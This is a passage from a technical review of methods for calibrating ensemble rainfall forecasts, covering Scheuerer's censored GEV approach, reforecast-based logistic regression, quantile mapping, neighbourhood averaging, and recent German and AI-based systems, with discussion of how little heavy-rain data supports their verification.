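Scheuerer compared the method with two established ones, trained on the same 30-day samples. Ordinary logistic regression fits a separate equation for the probability of exceeding each threshold, and the equations can contradict each other. Extended logistic regression, which Wilks proposed in 2009, avoids this by making the threshold itself a predictor. In Scheuerer's version, the chance of staying at or below a threshold q is

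log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b√q − d·x̄^(1/4)

so a single equation covers every amount. It contains the ensemble mean but no measure of how much the members differ. Taking the fourth root of the mean improved the results considerably.

Bayesian model averaging (BMA), as described by Sloughter, Raftery and colleagues in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Bayesian Model Averaging*, places a separate probability curve around each bias-corrected ensemble member and takes a weighted average of the curves. Members that contributed more skill in the training period get more weight. Each curve combines a probability of no rain with a gamma distribution for a power of the rain amount. Scheuerer used the square root because it fitted the German data much better than the usual cube root.

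### Skill against the raw ensemble

All the skill scores used the raw probability, obtained by counting ensemble members, as their reference. A score of 0.05 therefore means an error 5% lower than that of the raw probability.

| Method | Any rain | 5 mm | 10 mm | 15 mm | CRPS skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended logistic regression | 0.079 | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.052 |
| BMA | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
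| Censored GEV | 0.055 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.054 |

All three methods improved on the raw ensemble at every threshold. To test the differences, Scheuerer summed the CRPS over all gauges for each day and applied a paired t-test to the daily sums, which allows for dependence between gauges but assumes that days are independent. The censored GEV method was significantly better than the raw ensemble and BMA (p below 0.01 for both) but not than extended logistic regression (p = 0.63).

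These tests concern the CRPS, to which thresholds above 15 mm contribute very little. Scheuerer gives no test for the 15 mm column, where extended logistic regression was slightly ahead. The p-values therefore support the method for rain in general, but they don't show whether its 4% gain at 15 mm was due to chance.

Part of the gain also comes from removing the noise that arises when probabilities are estimated by counting members. For a perfect ensemble with M independent members, replacing these estimates with the exact probabilities would give a skill score of 1/(M + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 members. The same figure applies to the CRPS. At 15 mm, all three methods gained slightly less than this. The figure is only a rough guide, because the German members were not independent draws and no calibration can recover the exact probabilities. But gains of this size could come largely from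 removing noise, and the fair Brier score would have helped to test this.

### Better reliability or better resolution

Scheuerer also compared reliability and resolution, using the bias-corrected decomposition of Ferro and Fricker. BMA's probabilities were too low for medium and high amounts. Extended logistic regression was more reliable than the censored GEV method but had worse resolution. Scheuerer gives no numbers for this trade-off, so its size at 15 mm is unknown.

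Scheuerer finds the trade plausible because the censored GEV method uses the untransformed ensemble mean and so stays closer to the raw forecasts. This cannot be the whole explanation, because taking the fourth root keeps the ensemble means in the same order, and a one-to-one relabelling leaves resolution unchanged. On any one day, extended logistic regression gives a higher probability of 15 mm to gauges with higher means, with or without the root. A real difference in resolution must have another source, most likely the share of dry members and the mean difference, which the logistic equation lacks. The daily refitting could also contribute, because it changes the relation between the mean and the probability over the year.

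The bins may also explain some of it. Scheuerer sorted the probabilities into 11 bins, the lowest running from 0 to just under 5%. In the raw ensemble, a single member above the threshold gives exactly 5%, which puts the forecast in the second bin. If a calibration correctly lowers this to 3%, the forecast moves into the lowest bin with the forecasts of 0%. A method that lowers probabilities more would therefore lose more of its calculated resolution.

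### Looking 60 km around

To allow for rain forecast in the wrong place, Scheuerer's second version of the method replaces the forecast at the gauge with a weighted average of the forecasts at all grid points within a radius r. The weight of a point at distance d is proportional to 1 − (d/r)². A radius of 60 km includes about 1,400 grid points, and those within 32 km of the gauge carry half the total weight.

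Averaging hides some of the uncertainty, so the width of the curve gets an additional predictor:

w = β₀ + β₁D + β₂S

D is now the mean difference between the members' neighbourhood averages. S is the mean difference between grid points within each member, averaged over the members, and is large when rain is patchy. The fitted β₂ was larger than β₁ throughout the year, which suggests that position errors were an important source of uncertainty.

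Averaging also spreads mountain rain into nearby valleys. To limit this, Scheuerer divided the forecast at each grid point by a factor for its usual annual rainfall, averaged the results, and multiplied that average by the factor for the gauge's location.

The neighbourhood raised the CRPS skill from 0.054 to about 0.072, and the mountain correction raised it to about 0.076. Widening the radius in 10 km steps improved the forecasts significantly up to 50 km with the mountain correction, while widening it beyond 90 km made them significantly worse. Scheuerer chose 60 km using the same year as for verification, which tends to overstate the skill. The overstatement is probably small, because skill hardly changed between 50 and 80 km.

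The neighbourhood version improved both reliability and resolution, which surprised Scheuerer because averaging flattens the peaks in a forecast. The proposed explanation was that calibration often loses resolution by pulling forecasts towards the long-run frequency. If averaging has already made the forecasts more reliable, they need less correction afterwards, and the resolution this preserves could offset the loss from averaging.

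By the invariance argument, however, pulling forecasts towards the base rate costs no resolution as long as different forecasts stay different. A gentler pull then saves nothing, except where the bins create an apparent loss. A simpler explanation is that the surroundings contain information about the risk at the gauge. Imagine a region of ten equal districts, where a storm brings heavy rain to exactly one district on one day in ten. The model always gets the day right. The resolution for a single district then depends on how well the model places the storm:

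| Placement of the storm | Resolution of the local forecast | Resolution of the regional forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00008 | 0.0009 |
| Always right | 0.0099 | 0.0009 |

Using the forecast for the whole region increases resolution elevenfold if the model places rain at random, but reduces it by the same factor if placement is perfect. The local forecast is better only if the model places the rain in the right district more than about 31% of the time.

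If this explanation is right, larger neighbourhoods should work best when rain is hard to locate. Scheuerer and Hamill, in *Statistical Postprocessing of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts by Fitting Censored, Shifted Gamma Distributions*, found this pattern in 12 years of American forecasts. The largest radius they tried, about 300 km, gave the best results for forecasts four to five days ahead, but skill on the first day began to fall beyond about 200 km. Smaller neighbourhoods also worked better in the cool season, when rain is more predictable. They measured overall skill, so their results support the explanation but don't prove that the gain came from better resolution.

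### How strong is the evidence at 15 mm?

At 1,075 of the 1,136 gauges, six-hour rain exceeded 15 mm on less than 1% of days in 2011, or three days at most. Scheuerer still judged the forecasts at this threshold reliable, with good resolution, and credited the assumed shape of the curve. A parametric curve can be fitted to lighter rain and extended to heavier amounts, so it does not need many examples above 15 mm.

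The reliability diagrams support a large improvement over the raw ensemble, but they are much weaker evidence that the calibrated probabilities at 15 mm were right. Scheuerer estimated 90% confidence intervals with a block bootstrap and described them as rather wide at the high thresholds. At 0 and 5 mm, where events were plentiful, the curve deviated from the diagonal in a way that seemed systematic, and Scheuerer suspected that the assumed distribution was too inflexible. An equally large deviation at 15 mm could easily have fallen within the confidence intervals and gone undetected.

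By a rough calculation, the year contained few independent heavy-rain events. With the within-day correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier, the pool is equivalent to about 7,200 independent pairs. At a base rate of 0.2%, it would contain about 830 exceedances of 15 mm, equivalent to only about 14 independent events. Even if every gauge had exceeded the threshold on three days, the total would be equivalent to only about 60. Most of these events would also have low forecast probabilities, leaving very few for checking the high ones.

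Scheuerer wrote that the method still needed tests at more extreme thresholds and that firm conclusions would require a much larger verification sample.

### Later tests

Later studies have tested the same curve on longer records, but mostly not at higher rain amounts. In *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting*, Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2017) applied it to six-hour rain at 87 French stations from 2012 to 2015. The censored GEV method reduced the CRPS of the 35-member ensemble by 9.9%. Removing the counting noise from a perfect ensemble of that size would reduce its CRPS by only 2.8%, so the calibration probably corrected real faults here.

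At 15 mm, Taillardat and colleagues measured how well the forecasts supported yes-or-no decisions by comparing the share of events caught with the share of non-events that caused false alarms. Random forests did better than the censored GEV method, which did better than the raw ensemble. Random forests are collections of decision trees that find past cases similar to the current forecast, and they worked best with a heavy-tailed curve fitted to their output. The raw ensemble was at a disadvantage because its smallest non-zero probability is 2.9%, too coarse for an event that may occur less than 1% of the time. Taillardat and colleagues did not assess reliability for such events because they considered even four years of data to contain too few of them.

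Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, addressed that gap with one-day forecasts for 112 European stations in 2017 and 2018. They checked whether rain exceeded a threshold as often as forecast, and whether the amounts above it followed the forecast distribution. They trained a censored GEV distribution and a censored logistic distribution on 20 years of reforecasts. The logistic distribution's CRPS was about 1% better, but its tail was much too light, and it clearly failed both checks at 10 and 15 mm. Allen and colleagues judged only the GEV forecasts to be calibrated in the tail. The logistic regression in the German study used the square root of rainfall, which gave it a heavier tail, so this result does not count against it.

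The result for the GEV curve is encouraging but not conclusive. At 15 mm, its p-values were 0.83 for the amounts and 0.04 for the number of exceedances. The tests treated all 81,548 pairs as independent, and only about 400 of those pairs were above 15 mm. Both tests measure reliability but not resolution.

Statisticians have not settled on the GEV family either. In *Censored and shifted gamma distribution based EMOS model* (2015), a gamma distribution shifted to the left and censored at zero did slightly better than the GEV on 24-hour rain forecasts from an American and a Hungarian ensemble. Scheuerer and Hamill had chosen the same gamma family for their American study because the distribution of observed rain became less skewed as the forecast amount increased.

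Their highest threshold was 25 mm in 12 hours. At short lead times the calibrated probabilities were reliable, and they had better resolution than forecasts based on similar past cases. This is the best evidence that a successor of the German method works above 15 mm, but 25 mm in 12 hours is a lower average rate (2.1 mm an hour) than 15 mm in six hours (2.5 mm an hour).

Scheuerer and Hamill also found that successful calibration depended on a long training record. With one year of training data instead of eleven, the Brier skill score at 25 mm fell by up to 0.1 and the forecasts became overconfident. Adding data from 19 similar locations made the one-year sample almost twice as large as the eleven-year sample from a single location, but the forecasts were still worse than those trained on eleven years. Data from many gauges apparently cannot replace data from many different weather situations,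 which is a reason to doubt how well a 30-day sample can determine the tail, even with 1,136 gauges.

Scheuerer's method has since become a standard of comparison for newer techniques. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it to 12-hour rain forecasts from three AI weather models and reports that it generally improved calibration. A technique that widens the forecast range after each miss and narrows it after each hit came closer to the intended frequencies than this version did. The paper's separate results for extremes do not include Scheuerer's method, and they cover amounts above the local 95th percentile, which are far more common than 15 mm in six hours in Germany.

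Lerch, Schulz and colleagues (2025) have since published the larger German sample that Scheuerer asked for, in *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)*. It contains forecasts from the same ensemble and its successors for December 2010 to June 2023, with hourly rain readings from 170 stations. If the weather were similar throughout, twelve and a half years of data would reduce the sampling errors of a one-year study by a factor of about 3.5. The weather service changed the forecasting system several times during that period, for example by adopting a finer grid in 2018 and a new model in 2021, so a calibration would have to adapt to each change. Lerch and colleagues note that earlier studies used parts of the archive mainly for wind gusts, and their own demonstration also forecasts gusts.

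## Experiments with long records of past forecasts

The German experiment had little heavy rain for either training or verification. Scheuerer fitted each day's calibration to about 30 days of weather and tested the results on a single year. More training data would not have made the verification more precise. Even if a calibration fitted to twenty years of forecasts is very good, a test over one summer could fail to show it.

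Weather services can ease both shortages by running one fixed version of their model on past dates. These reforecasts put decades of weather through the same system. Keeping old forecasts is not enough, because services upgrade their models about once a year and each upgrade changes the errors. With reforecasts, a researcher leaves out one year, fits the calibration to the others, scores it on the missing year, and repeats this for every year. The whole record then counts towards the verification, but no calibration is scored on outcomes used to fit it.

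### Twenty autumns of American rain

Hamill and colleagues carried out this kind of test in 2008, using 15-member reforecasts from two models. ECMWF had made one set with its 2005 model, once a week from 1 September to 1 December in 1982–2001. The other set came from a 1998 version of the American Global Forecast System (GFS), which had a much coarser grid. The events were more than 1, 5 or 10 mm of rain in 12 hours at points 32 km apart across the United States. The rain data were interpolated from gauge readings to these points, so they were less accurate in areas with few gauges, such as the mountainous West.

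The calibration was a logistic regression, fitted separately for each threshold, grid point and lead time:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁x̄^(1/4) + β₂s^(1/4)

Here P is the probability of exceeding the threshold, x̄ is the ensemble mean and s is the standard deviation of the members. Taking fourth roots of the rain amounts made them less skewed and slightly improved the reliability of high probabilities. Days with heavier forecast rain also had more weight in the fitting. For the 10 mm threshold, the weight was 1 when the ensemble mean was 10 mm, 0.43 when it was 1 mm, and 0.14 when it was 0 mm.

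Each grid point had 14 dates a year, so leaving out one year left 19 × 14 = 266 training cases. If rain exceeds 10 mm in 2% of 12-hour periods, those cases include about five events from which to estimate the regression's three coefficients. The resulting noise was visible on a map for 17 November 1991, where the ensemble mean varied smoothly but the calibrated probabilities were patchy and fell almost to zero in part of western Nebraska.

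### Borrowing cases from similar places

To reduce this noise, Hamill and colleagues added data from ten other grid points to each fit, which raised the number of cases from 266 to 2,926. Ideally, an added point has the same rain climate as the original, the same climate in the model, the same relation between forecasts and observations, and independent forecast errors. There were too few weekly reforecasts to compare the model's climate or its errors reliably, so they matched points using observed rain alone.

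For each pair of grid points, the program used 25 years of data to compare how often daily rain exceeded six amounts from 1 to 50 mm at that time of year. It measured the mismatch as the largest difference between the two sets of frequencies. It then picked the best match within about 800 km, ruled out everything within about 110 km of the points already in use, and repeated the search until it had ten locations. The map of probabilities then became much smoother.

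Pooling places with similar rain assumes that they also have similar forecast errors. If the model forecasts too much rain on one side of a mountain range and too little on the other, pooling the two sides gives an average error that is wrong for both. The extra cases also come from the same 266 dates, so they add no new weather situations.

### Better reliability, fewer high probabilities

At 5 mm the raw forecasts from both models scored worse than the long-run frequencies one, three and five days ahead, and at 10 mm neither model had any skill at any lead time. This was partly because the skill score was stricter, calculated within groups of similar climate, and because the short periods and fine verification grid made the task harder. But the ensembles also forecast heavy rain too often during the American daytime, and their members were too similar in the first few days. At the higher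 thresholds this overconfidence lowered skill so much that the scores improved somewhat with lead time, as the members spread apart.

Calibration with the weekly reforecasts greatly improved reliability at every lead time. The forecasts became much less sharp, with far fewer high probabilities, but both models now had positive skill. At 1 mm, a calibrated ECMWF forecast for three to three and a half days ahead was as good as a raw one for a day and a half ahead. The gains were larger at 5 and 10 mm. Calibrated forecasts from the old GFS model were much better than raw forecasts from ECMWF's newer one.

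The two calibrated systems also show that reliability alone does not make a forecast skilful. One day ahead, the GFS probabilities for 5 mm seemed slightly more reliable than ECMWF's, but ECMWF had more skill because it issued high probabilities more often and rain usually followed. Five days ahead, the GFS forecasts contained so little useful information that the calibrated probabilities were almost the same as the long-run frequencies, and the skill was close to zero.

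Hamill and colleagues did not split these scores into REL and RES, because the grid points had different base rates. The positive skill after calibration shows that the forecasts could separate wetter days from drier ones in places with similar climates. But the study cannot show whether calibration raised resolution or only made existing resolution usable, because it does not give RES values from before and after calibration.

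The confidence intervals for overall skill were very narrow, but high probabilities of heavy rain were forecast so rarely that their observed frequencies had much wider intervals at the higher thresholds. Although the record spans twenty years, it contains only 280 dates, fewer than the German year. But dates a week apart are nearly independent, and the results do not depend on the weather of a single autumn.

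### How much training each threshold needs

Hamill and colleagues used daily forecasts from the 2005 model to compare training samples directly. They calibrated the forecasts for 1 September to 1 December 2005 in three ways: with the latest 30 days available, with the weekly reforecasts, and, for the GFS only, with 25 years of daily reforecasts. Only the first two samples included supplementary locations. The last column below assumes a base rate of 2%.

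| Training sample | Dates | Locations | Cases | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 30 days | 30 | 11 | 330 | 7 |
| Weekly reforecasts, 20 years | 280 | 11 | 3,080 | 62 |
| Daily GFS reforecasts, 25 years | about 2,300 | 1 | about 2,300 | 46 |

At 1 mm, where even a month contains plenty of events, the 30-day sample was nearly as good as the reforecasts. At 5 mm it was clearly worse, and at 10 mm using reforecasts instead was worth at least a day and a half of lead time. An ECMWF forecast two days ahead, calibrated with reforecasts, had as much skill as one half a day ahead, calibrated with the 30-day sample. This is strong evidence that rarer events need more training data, although it comes from one autumn and 10 mm in 12 hours is not extreme.

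The daily GFS reforecasts were only slightly better than the weekly ones, and Hamill and colleagues concluded that daily reforecasts may not be necessary for this purpose. However, the weekly sample also had ten extra locations and ended up with more cases, so the comparison changed two things at once. It suggests that extra locations can substitute for extra dates when the sample already spans twenty years. In the later American study by Scheuerer and Hamill, 19 extra locations could not make up for having only one year of data.

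In the Swiss study *Improving the reliability of COSMO-LEPS forecasts of rare precipitation events*, Fundel, Liniger and colleagues used 30 years of reforecasts to calibrate daily rain forecasts from a regional ensemble. Calibrated forecasts for day four were as skilful as raw forecasts for day one, mainly because calibration improved reliability. Small subsets of the reforecasts were enough for frequent rain, but forecasts of rare events lost skill when the record was shorter.

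### Quantile mapping

Fundel and colleagues described each forecast by how rare its rain amount was in the model's own climate. Quantile mapping goes one step further and replaces the forecast with the amount that is equally rare in the observations. If F_f(x) is the share of past forecasts at or below x, and Fₒ is the same function for observed rain, the corrected amount is

y = Fₒ⁻¹(F_f(x))

*Calibrating ensemble reliability whilst preserving spatial structure* (Flowerdew, 2014) gives an example in which the 95th percentile is 6.2 mm in the model and 6.8 mm in the observations, so a forecast of 6.2 mm is adjusted to 6.8 mm.

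Quantile mapping can give different probabilities to days that had the same raw probability, so it does more than relabel the raw probabilities. Suppose 8 mm in the model is as rare as 10 mm in reality. After the correction, the probability of more than 10 mm is the share of members that originally had more than 8 mm. A day when every member gives 9 mm and a day when every member gives 1 mm both have a raw probability of 0, but the correction raises the first to 100% and leaves the second at 0. Separating days in this way can raise resolution, but quantile mapping can also lower it by merging days that had different raw probabilities.

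Quantile mapping also cannot correct overconfidence. Suppose an ensemble's members are always identical and produce heavy rain exactly as often as it occurs, but on the right day only 40% of the time. The model's climate already matches the observed climate, so quantile mapping changes nothing, and forecasts of 100% still come true only 40% of the time.

ECMWF researchers added a second step to deal with this problem. *Statistical postprocessing of dual-resolution ensemble precipitation forecasts across Europe* (Gascón, Lavers and colleagues, 2019) tested ensembles that mixed members on an 18 km grid with members on a 29 km grid, which need less computing. The researchers trained the quantile mapping on 20 summers of reforecasts, using nine start dates a year and 50 supplementary locations per grid point. The resulting 9,000 cases for each member came from only 180 dates.

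For the second step, they ranked the corrected members from driest to wettest and counted how often each rank came closest to the observed rain. In forecasts of heavy rain, the drier members were closest more often, so those members received more weight and the probabilities of heavy rain fell. The reforecasts had 11 members and the real-time ensemble had 51, so they fitted a smooth curve to the 11 weights and divided it into 51 weights.

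The test covered daily rain above 0.1, 5 and 10 mm in June to August 2016. Calibration improved reliability at every threshold and lead time. Resolution rose considerably for light rain on day one and somewhat on day five with quantile mapping alone, but by day ten both versions of calibration lowered it. Gascón and colleagues had expected calibration to preserve resolution. They suggested that the supplementary locations were poor matches in some mountainous or dry areas, and that the weighting may have undone some of the benefit of quantile mapping.

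The training data covered twenty years, but the verification period was only one summer. Gascón and colleagues attributed the noisy reliability curves at 10 mm and at long lead times to this short period. The loss of resolution on day ten could be real, but one summer provides little evidence for it at the highest threshold. More consistently, an ensemble with 40 members on each grid had better resolution than one with 50 members on the finer grid alone, at nearly all thresholds and lead times. This improvement came from better underlying forecasts, not from calibration.

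### Correcting the probabilities directly

Flowerdew compared quantile mapping with a method that replaces each raw probability with the frequency that followed it in the past. The method uses five probability classes and collects cases from a growing area around each grid point until a class contains at least 200. If 200 cases are independent, the error is about 7% of the estimate when the true frequency is 50%, 21% when it is 10%, and 70% when it is 1%. The method then adjusts the ensemble members' rain amounts to match the new probabilities, keeping the members in the same order at each point so that storms retain their shape.

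Flowerdew trained both methods on one year of ordinary forecasts and tested them on two years of 12-hour rain over Europe, using the ECMWF, Met Office and American ensembles. Quantile mapping slightly improved both reliability and resolution. The direct method removed most of the unreliability and did as well as or better than quantile mapping in almost every comparison. It also raised resolution, which one-to-one relabelling cannot do. Much of that gain disappeared when Flowerdew forced the method to use the same correction everywhere, so that part had come from correcting different places differently, as in the earlier example of the mountain and valley stations.

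For the rarest 1% of rain amounts, the direct method slightly reduced the ability of the Met Office and American ensembles to separate events from non-events between about days four and nine. Flowerdew attributes this to the limited number of members. If one member in 20 exceeds the threshold but the event follows only 2% of the time, the corrected probability should be 2%, which 20 equally weighted members cannot represent. The corrected ensemble may then have no member above the threshold, so the day looks the same as days when the raw forecast showed no risk. Spreading the corrected probabilities over several copies of the ensemble reduces this loss.

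The test included thresholds up to the 99.9th percentile, which each grid box exceeded only once or twice in two years. Even at that threshold, calibration removed nearly all the unreliability and generally improved resolution. Flowerdew calculated no confidence intervals but considered the results trustworthy because they were similar across ensembles, lead times and variables. For extreme rain, this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three ensembles were tested on the same few storms and one storm can cover many of the 1,532 grid boxes.

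Flowerdew trained on a year of daily forecasts rather than on ECMWF's reforecasts. The year provided four times as many cases as the reforecasts, which then had 90 for each time of year. The daily forecasts also had 50 perturbed members, against four in the reforecasts, and the direct method performed worse when trained with fewer members. The reforecast cases were more independent, but Flowerdew did not test whether that matters more than the extra cases and members.

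### Frequency matching with a short memory

The American weather service took a cheaper approach in 2004. Zhu and Luo, in *Precipitation Calibration Based on the Frequency-Matching Method*, describe a form of quantile mapping that compares forecast and observed frequencies across a whole region and updates them daily:

new average = (1 − W) × old average + W × today's frequency

With W = 0.02, the last 50 days carry 64% of the weight. The method needs little storage and adapts by itself when the model changes, so it requires no reforecasts.

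The method works well for ordinary rain. In the winter of 2000–01, an early version that used a shorter record of past forecasts reduced REL from 0.016 to 0.003 for forecasts of more than 2.5 mm of rain in a day, made about two days ahead. Most of the improvement was in the higher probabilities, and those around 5% did not improve.

The benefit was limited at higher thresholds, which Zhu and Luo attribute to fewer training cases and large seasonal changes. They warn that a short window may contain no extreme events, and contrast their method with one that searches a long reforecast record for similar past forecasts. The correction also leaves forecasts of zero rain unchanged, so it cannot help when the model misses rain completely. If the model puts rain in the wrong place, correcting the amounts may make the forecast worse.

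### The reforecasts available now

ECMWF runs new reforecasts with each version of its model. According to ECMWF's *Detailed model description*, the medium-range set covers the past 20 years, and its start dates have been four days apart since November 2024. The May 2026 upgrade did not change ECMWF's reforecast configurations. The American agency NOAA instead made one large set for version 12 of its Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS). NOAA's *Description of reforecast data* covers the public files for 2000–2019, and *GEFSv12 reforecast dataset for supporting subseasonal and hydrometeorological applications* describes an additional set for 1989–1999. A research set, ECMWF's *Lower-resolution extended-range reforecasts for the period 1959-2023 (47R3)*, goes back much further but uses a coarser grid.

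| Reforecasts | Period | Start dates | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, medium range | Past 20 years | Every four days | 11 |
| ECMWF, sub-seasonal | Past 20 years | Every two days | 11 |
| ECMWF, research | 1959–2023 | Four a month | 11 |
| NOAA, GEFS version 12 | 1989–2019 | Daily | 5, or 11 once a week |

Reforecasts are now central to verification as well as training. ECMWF's *Creation of SUBS-M-Climate* states that real-time forecasts from a single system are far too few to establish its performance, and bases the sub-seasonal verification on reforecasts. ECMWF's *Creation of M-Climate* does the same for the medium range. Reforecasts have smaller ensembles, which puts them at a disadvantage. Even for a perfect ensemble, estimating probabilities by counting members instead of using the exact probabilities accounts for 8% of the Brier score with 11 members and 2% with 51, so a fair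 comparison has to adjust for ensemble size.

A reforecast record can also contain many forecast values but few observed events. An earlier ECMWF set-up described the model's climate at each time of year with 1,980 values, from nine start dates, 20 years and 11 members. Before 2015 it used only 500 values, which made the estimate more prone to sampling errors, according to ECMWF's *Creation of ER-M-Climate*. For any one lead time, the 1,980 values correspond to only 180 observed outcomes, which would include about two events at each place if the base rate is 1%. Quantile mapping needs both the forecast and observed distributions, and the observed one is much harder to estimate unless a longer rain record is available.

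### When old forecasts stop being representative

A reforecast record is most useful while the model that produced it is still in operation. ECMWF's May 2026 upgrade changed how its model handles convection and rain formation, partly to improve the movement of rain from sea to land. ECMWF also reported improvements to known problems with sudden, heavy, localised rain. A calibration trained on the previous version could therefore correct for errors that the new model no longer makes.

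NOAA has had difficulty keeping the reforecasts and the operational model on the same version for its next ensemble. Fu and Barton (2025), in *GEFSv13 updates*, reported crashes, software bugs and a wrong wave setting in the reforecasts for version 13. The planned operational model had also changed in the meantime. NOAA therefore decided to switch the reforecasts to the newer model, because using the same version for both is crucial for calibration. Version 12 was still in use in June 2026, when the National Weather Service's *Upgrade of the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS) to Version 12.3.20* (2026) announced a minor fix. Version 13 cannot go into operation until the main global model is upgraded, which the National Weather Service's *Soliciting Public Comments through May 15, 2026 on the Proposed Upgrade* (2026) proposed for October 2026.

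Even with a fixed model, the quality of the starting data changes as the observing network improves. NOAA's reforecasts for 2000–2019 start from a newer reconstruction of past weather than those for 1989–1999, and *The reanalysis for the Global Ensemble Forecast System, version 12* reports that the newer one is generally better. If the older forecasts are therefore less accurate, a calibration trained on them will give today's forecasts too little weight and pull the probabilities too far towards the base rate. In Hamill and colleagues' study, the reforecasts also started from older data than the 2005 forecasts did, but they were still much better than 30 days of matching forecasts for calibrating heavy rain.

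A warming climate creates a similar problem if it changes how often heavy rain occurs. The midpoint of a 20-year record is about ten years in the past, and the midpoint of the 1959–2023 set is 1991. Quantile mapping can still work if the model's climate and the real one change together, but amounts larger than any in the record require extrapolation.

If the true base rate has risen from 1% to 1.2%, a calibration that falls back on the old rate would be too low by a sixth. Sampling error at a single place is even larger. ECMWF's medium-range reforecasts provide about 1,900 dates in 20 years, and even if all were independent, an estimated base rate of 1% would have a standard error of 23% of its value. Using only the last ten years would halve the average age of the data but raise this error to 32%. For rare events, discarding old years to keep up with a changing climate could therefore add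 more error than it removes.

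## Recent systems tested on a year kept out of training

Researchers working with reforecasts leave out each year in turn, but this is harder with the newest AI systems. One of the models below took about ten days to train on 128 processors, so few developers would repeat the training twenty times, leaving out a different year each time. Developers usually train once and keep a recent year for testing.

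### What a held-out year can and cannot do

Testing a system on a held-out year prevents its fit to the training data from inflating its score. In the 1,000-day example, REL was zero after relabelling only because the new labels came from the same days. On another 1,000 days with the same risks, REL would average about 0.0007, half from noise in the new data and half from errors in the labels. A neural network with millions of adjustable weights can fit its training data far more closely than three labels can, so its training score is an even worse guide to how it will perform on new weather.

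If test days are chosen at random, they are not fully separate from the training data, because a wet spell can put one day in the training sample and the next in the test. *High-resolution Calibrated Probabilistic Hourly Precipitation from a Deterministic Forecast* (Hamill, 2026) describes a neural network that turns a single forecast of American rain into hourly probabilities. For an updated version, *Methodological Changes to the Attention ResUNet Hourly Precipitation Postprocessor* (Hamill, 2026) assigns whole weeks to either training or testing, so a storm can fall in both samples only near the boundary between two weeks.

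Hamill then compared the two versions on 447 start times from four months of 2025. For more than 5 mm in an hour, 12 hours ahead, the Brier skill score rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Hamill does not say whether the new training data excluded those months. Testing on a completely separate year would remove that doubt. The reliability curves at 5 mm were still irregular at the highest probabilities, which made up less than one forecast in a thousand.

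Developers also have to avoid using the test year to choose settings, as Scheuerer did with the 60 km radius. Even if they do, the test includes only one year's heavy rain. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, trained Google's global AI weather model on data up to the end of 2023 and tested it on all of 2024. They calculated Brier scores only for thresholds up to 4 mm in six hours because heavier events were too sparse to evaluate reliably. The developers of the German and satellite-trained systems described below also tested on 2024, so good results from all three would not show that they work equally well in other years.

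### Heavy rain within 40 km

Forecasting rain over an area instead of at a gauge can provide more events from a single year. Hess (2025), in *Radar Maxima*, did this with ICON-D2-EPS, a 20-member successor to the German ensemble that Scheuerer calibrated. The training data run from December 2010 to the end of 2023. Hess accepted the model changes during that period to get a longer record, and used the 2024 forecasts only for verification.

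Hess took the hourly radar rain within 40 km of each of 399 weather stations and calculated the amount that was exceeded in only 5% of that circle. Hess used this 95% quantile instead of the maximum, which could come from a faulty radar pixel. The quantile is above 5 mm when more than 5 mm falls on at least 250 of the circle's 5,000 km².

A larger area raises the base rate because a storm can hit it in more places. In the earlier example of ten districts, the base rate was 1% for each district but 10% for the region. The forecast also becomes easier. If a model always gets the day right but places the storm at random, its skill score is 1 for the region and only 0.09 for a single district, even after calibration.

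For real German rain, the average time between events was as follows:

| Rain in one hour | At one gauge | 95% quantile within 40 km | 99% quantile within 40 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 1.09 months | 11.1 days | 5.89 days |
| 10 mm | 4.35 months | 1.61 months | 16.7 days |
| 25 mm | 4.34 years | 4.27 years | 4.25 months |
| 40 mm | 30.0 years | 41.3 years | 2.52 years |

At 5 mm, the area event is three times as common as the gauge event. At 25 mm it is no longer more common, because such heavy rain seldom covers 5% of the circle. The 99% quantile requires only about 50 km² of heavy rain and keeps the base rate much higher. Hess considers it a promising alternative, partly because forecasters wanted stronger signals.

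Hess limited the verification to 5 mm an hour because heavier rain is much rarer. By the same figures, the 399 circles together would have about 13,000 days above 5 mm in an average year, but only about 93 above 25 mm. Each circle contains five stations on average, so neighbouring circles often record the same storm, and the 93 exceedances might therefore come from fewer than 20 separate storms. The exceedances would also be spread over every hour of the day, while Hess's reliability diagrams cover a single hour, three hours after the noon forecast.

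### What Radar Maxima improved

Hess calibrated the forecasts in two steps. Linear regression first estimated the rain amount from the ensemble and the latest observations, with predictors selected from about 400 candidates. Logistic regression then converted this estimate into probabilities. Each station had its own logistic equation up to 3 mm an hour, but from 5 mm upwards stations shared one so that there were enough events to fit it.

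At 5 mm, the raw ensemble had little skill beyond 12 hours, while Radar Maxima still had significant skill at 21 hours, the longest lead time. However, Hess scored the raw probabilities against gauges and the calibrated ones against the radar quantiles, so the two forecasts were tested on different events. Hess acknowledges that the effects of calibration and of the larger area are difficult to separate. A fairer test would calculate the 95% quantile within the 40 km circle for each ensemble member, then score the raw share of members whose quantile exceeds 5 mm against the same radar data.

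Radar Maxima was more reliable than the raw gauge forecasts, but its probabilities above 5% were still too high. An unusually dry year probably does not explain this, because the average forecast almost matched the base rate. Very low probabilities were slightly too low, which balanced the excess above 5%.

The forecasts were also sharper than the raw ensemble's. As lead time increased, their standard deviation fell from 80% to 60% of the standard deviation of the observed outcomes, while the raw ensemble's fell from just under 60% to between 30% and 40%. For perfectly reliable forecasts, the square of this ratio equals the Brier skill score, so a ratio of 80% would mean a score of 0.64. The actual score must have been lower because the high probabilities were exaggerated.

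On 27 June 2024, radar recorded up to 92 mm of rain in an hour. The raw probability of more than 10 mm reached 65% at individual grid points. The calibrated Radar Maxima forecast gave probabilities of up to 100% for areas, in fewer places than an uncalibrated area forecast did. But Radar Maxima completely missed the most intense rain, on the north German coast, because the ensemble gave no sign of it.

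### A generative model tested on 2021

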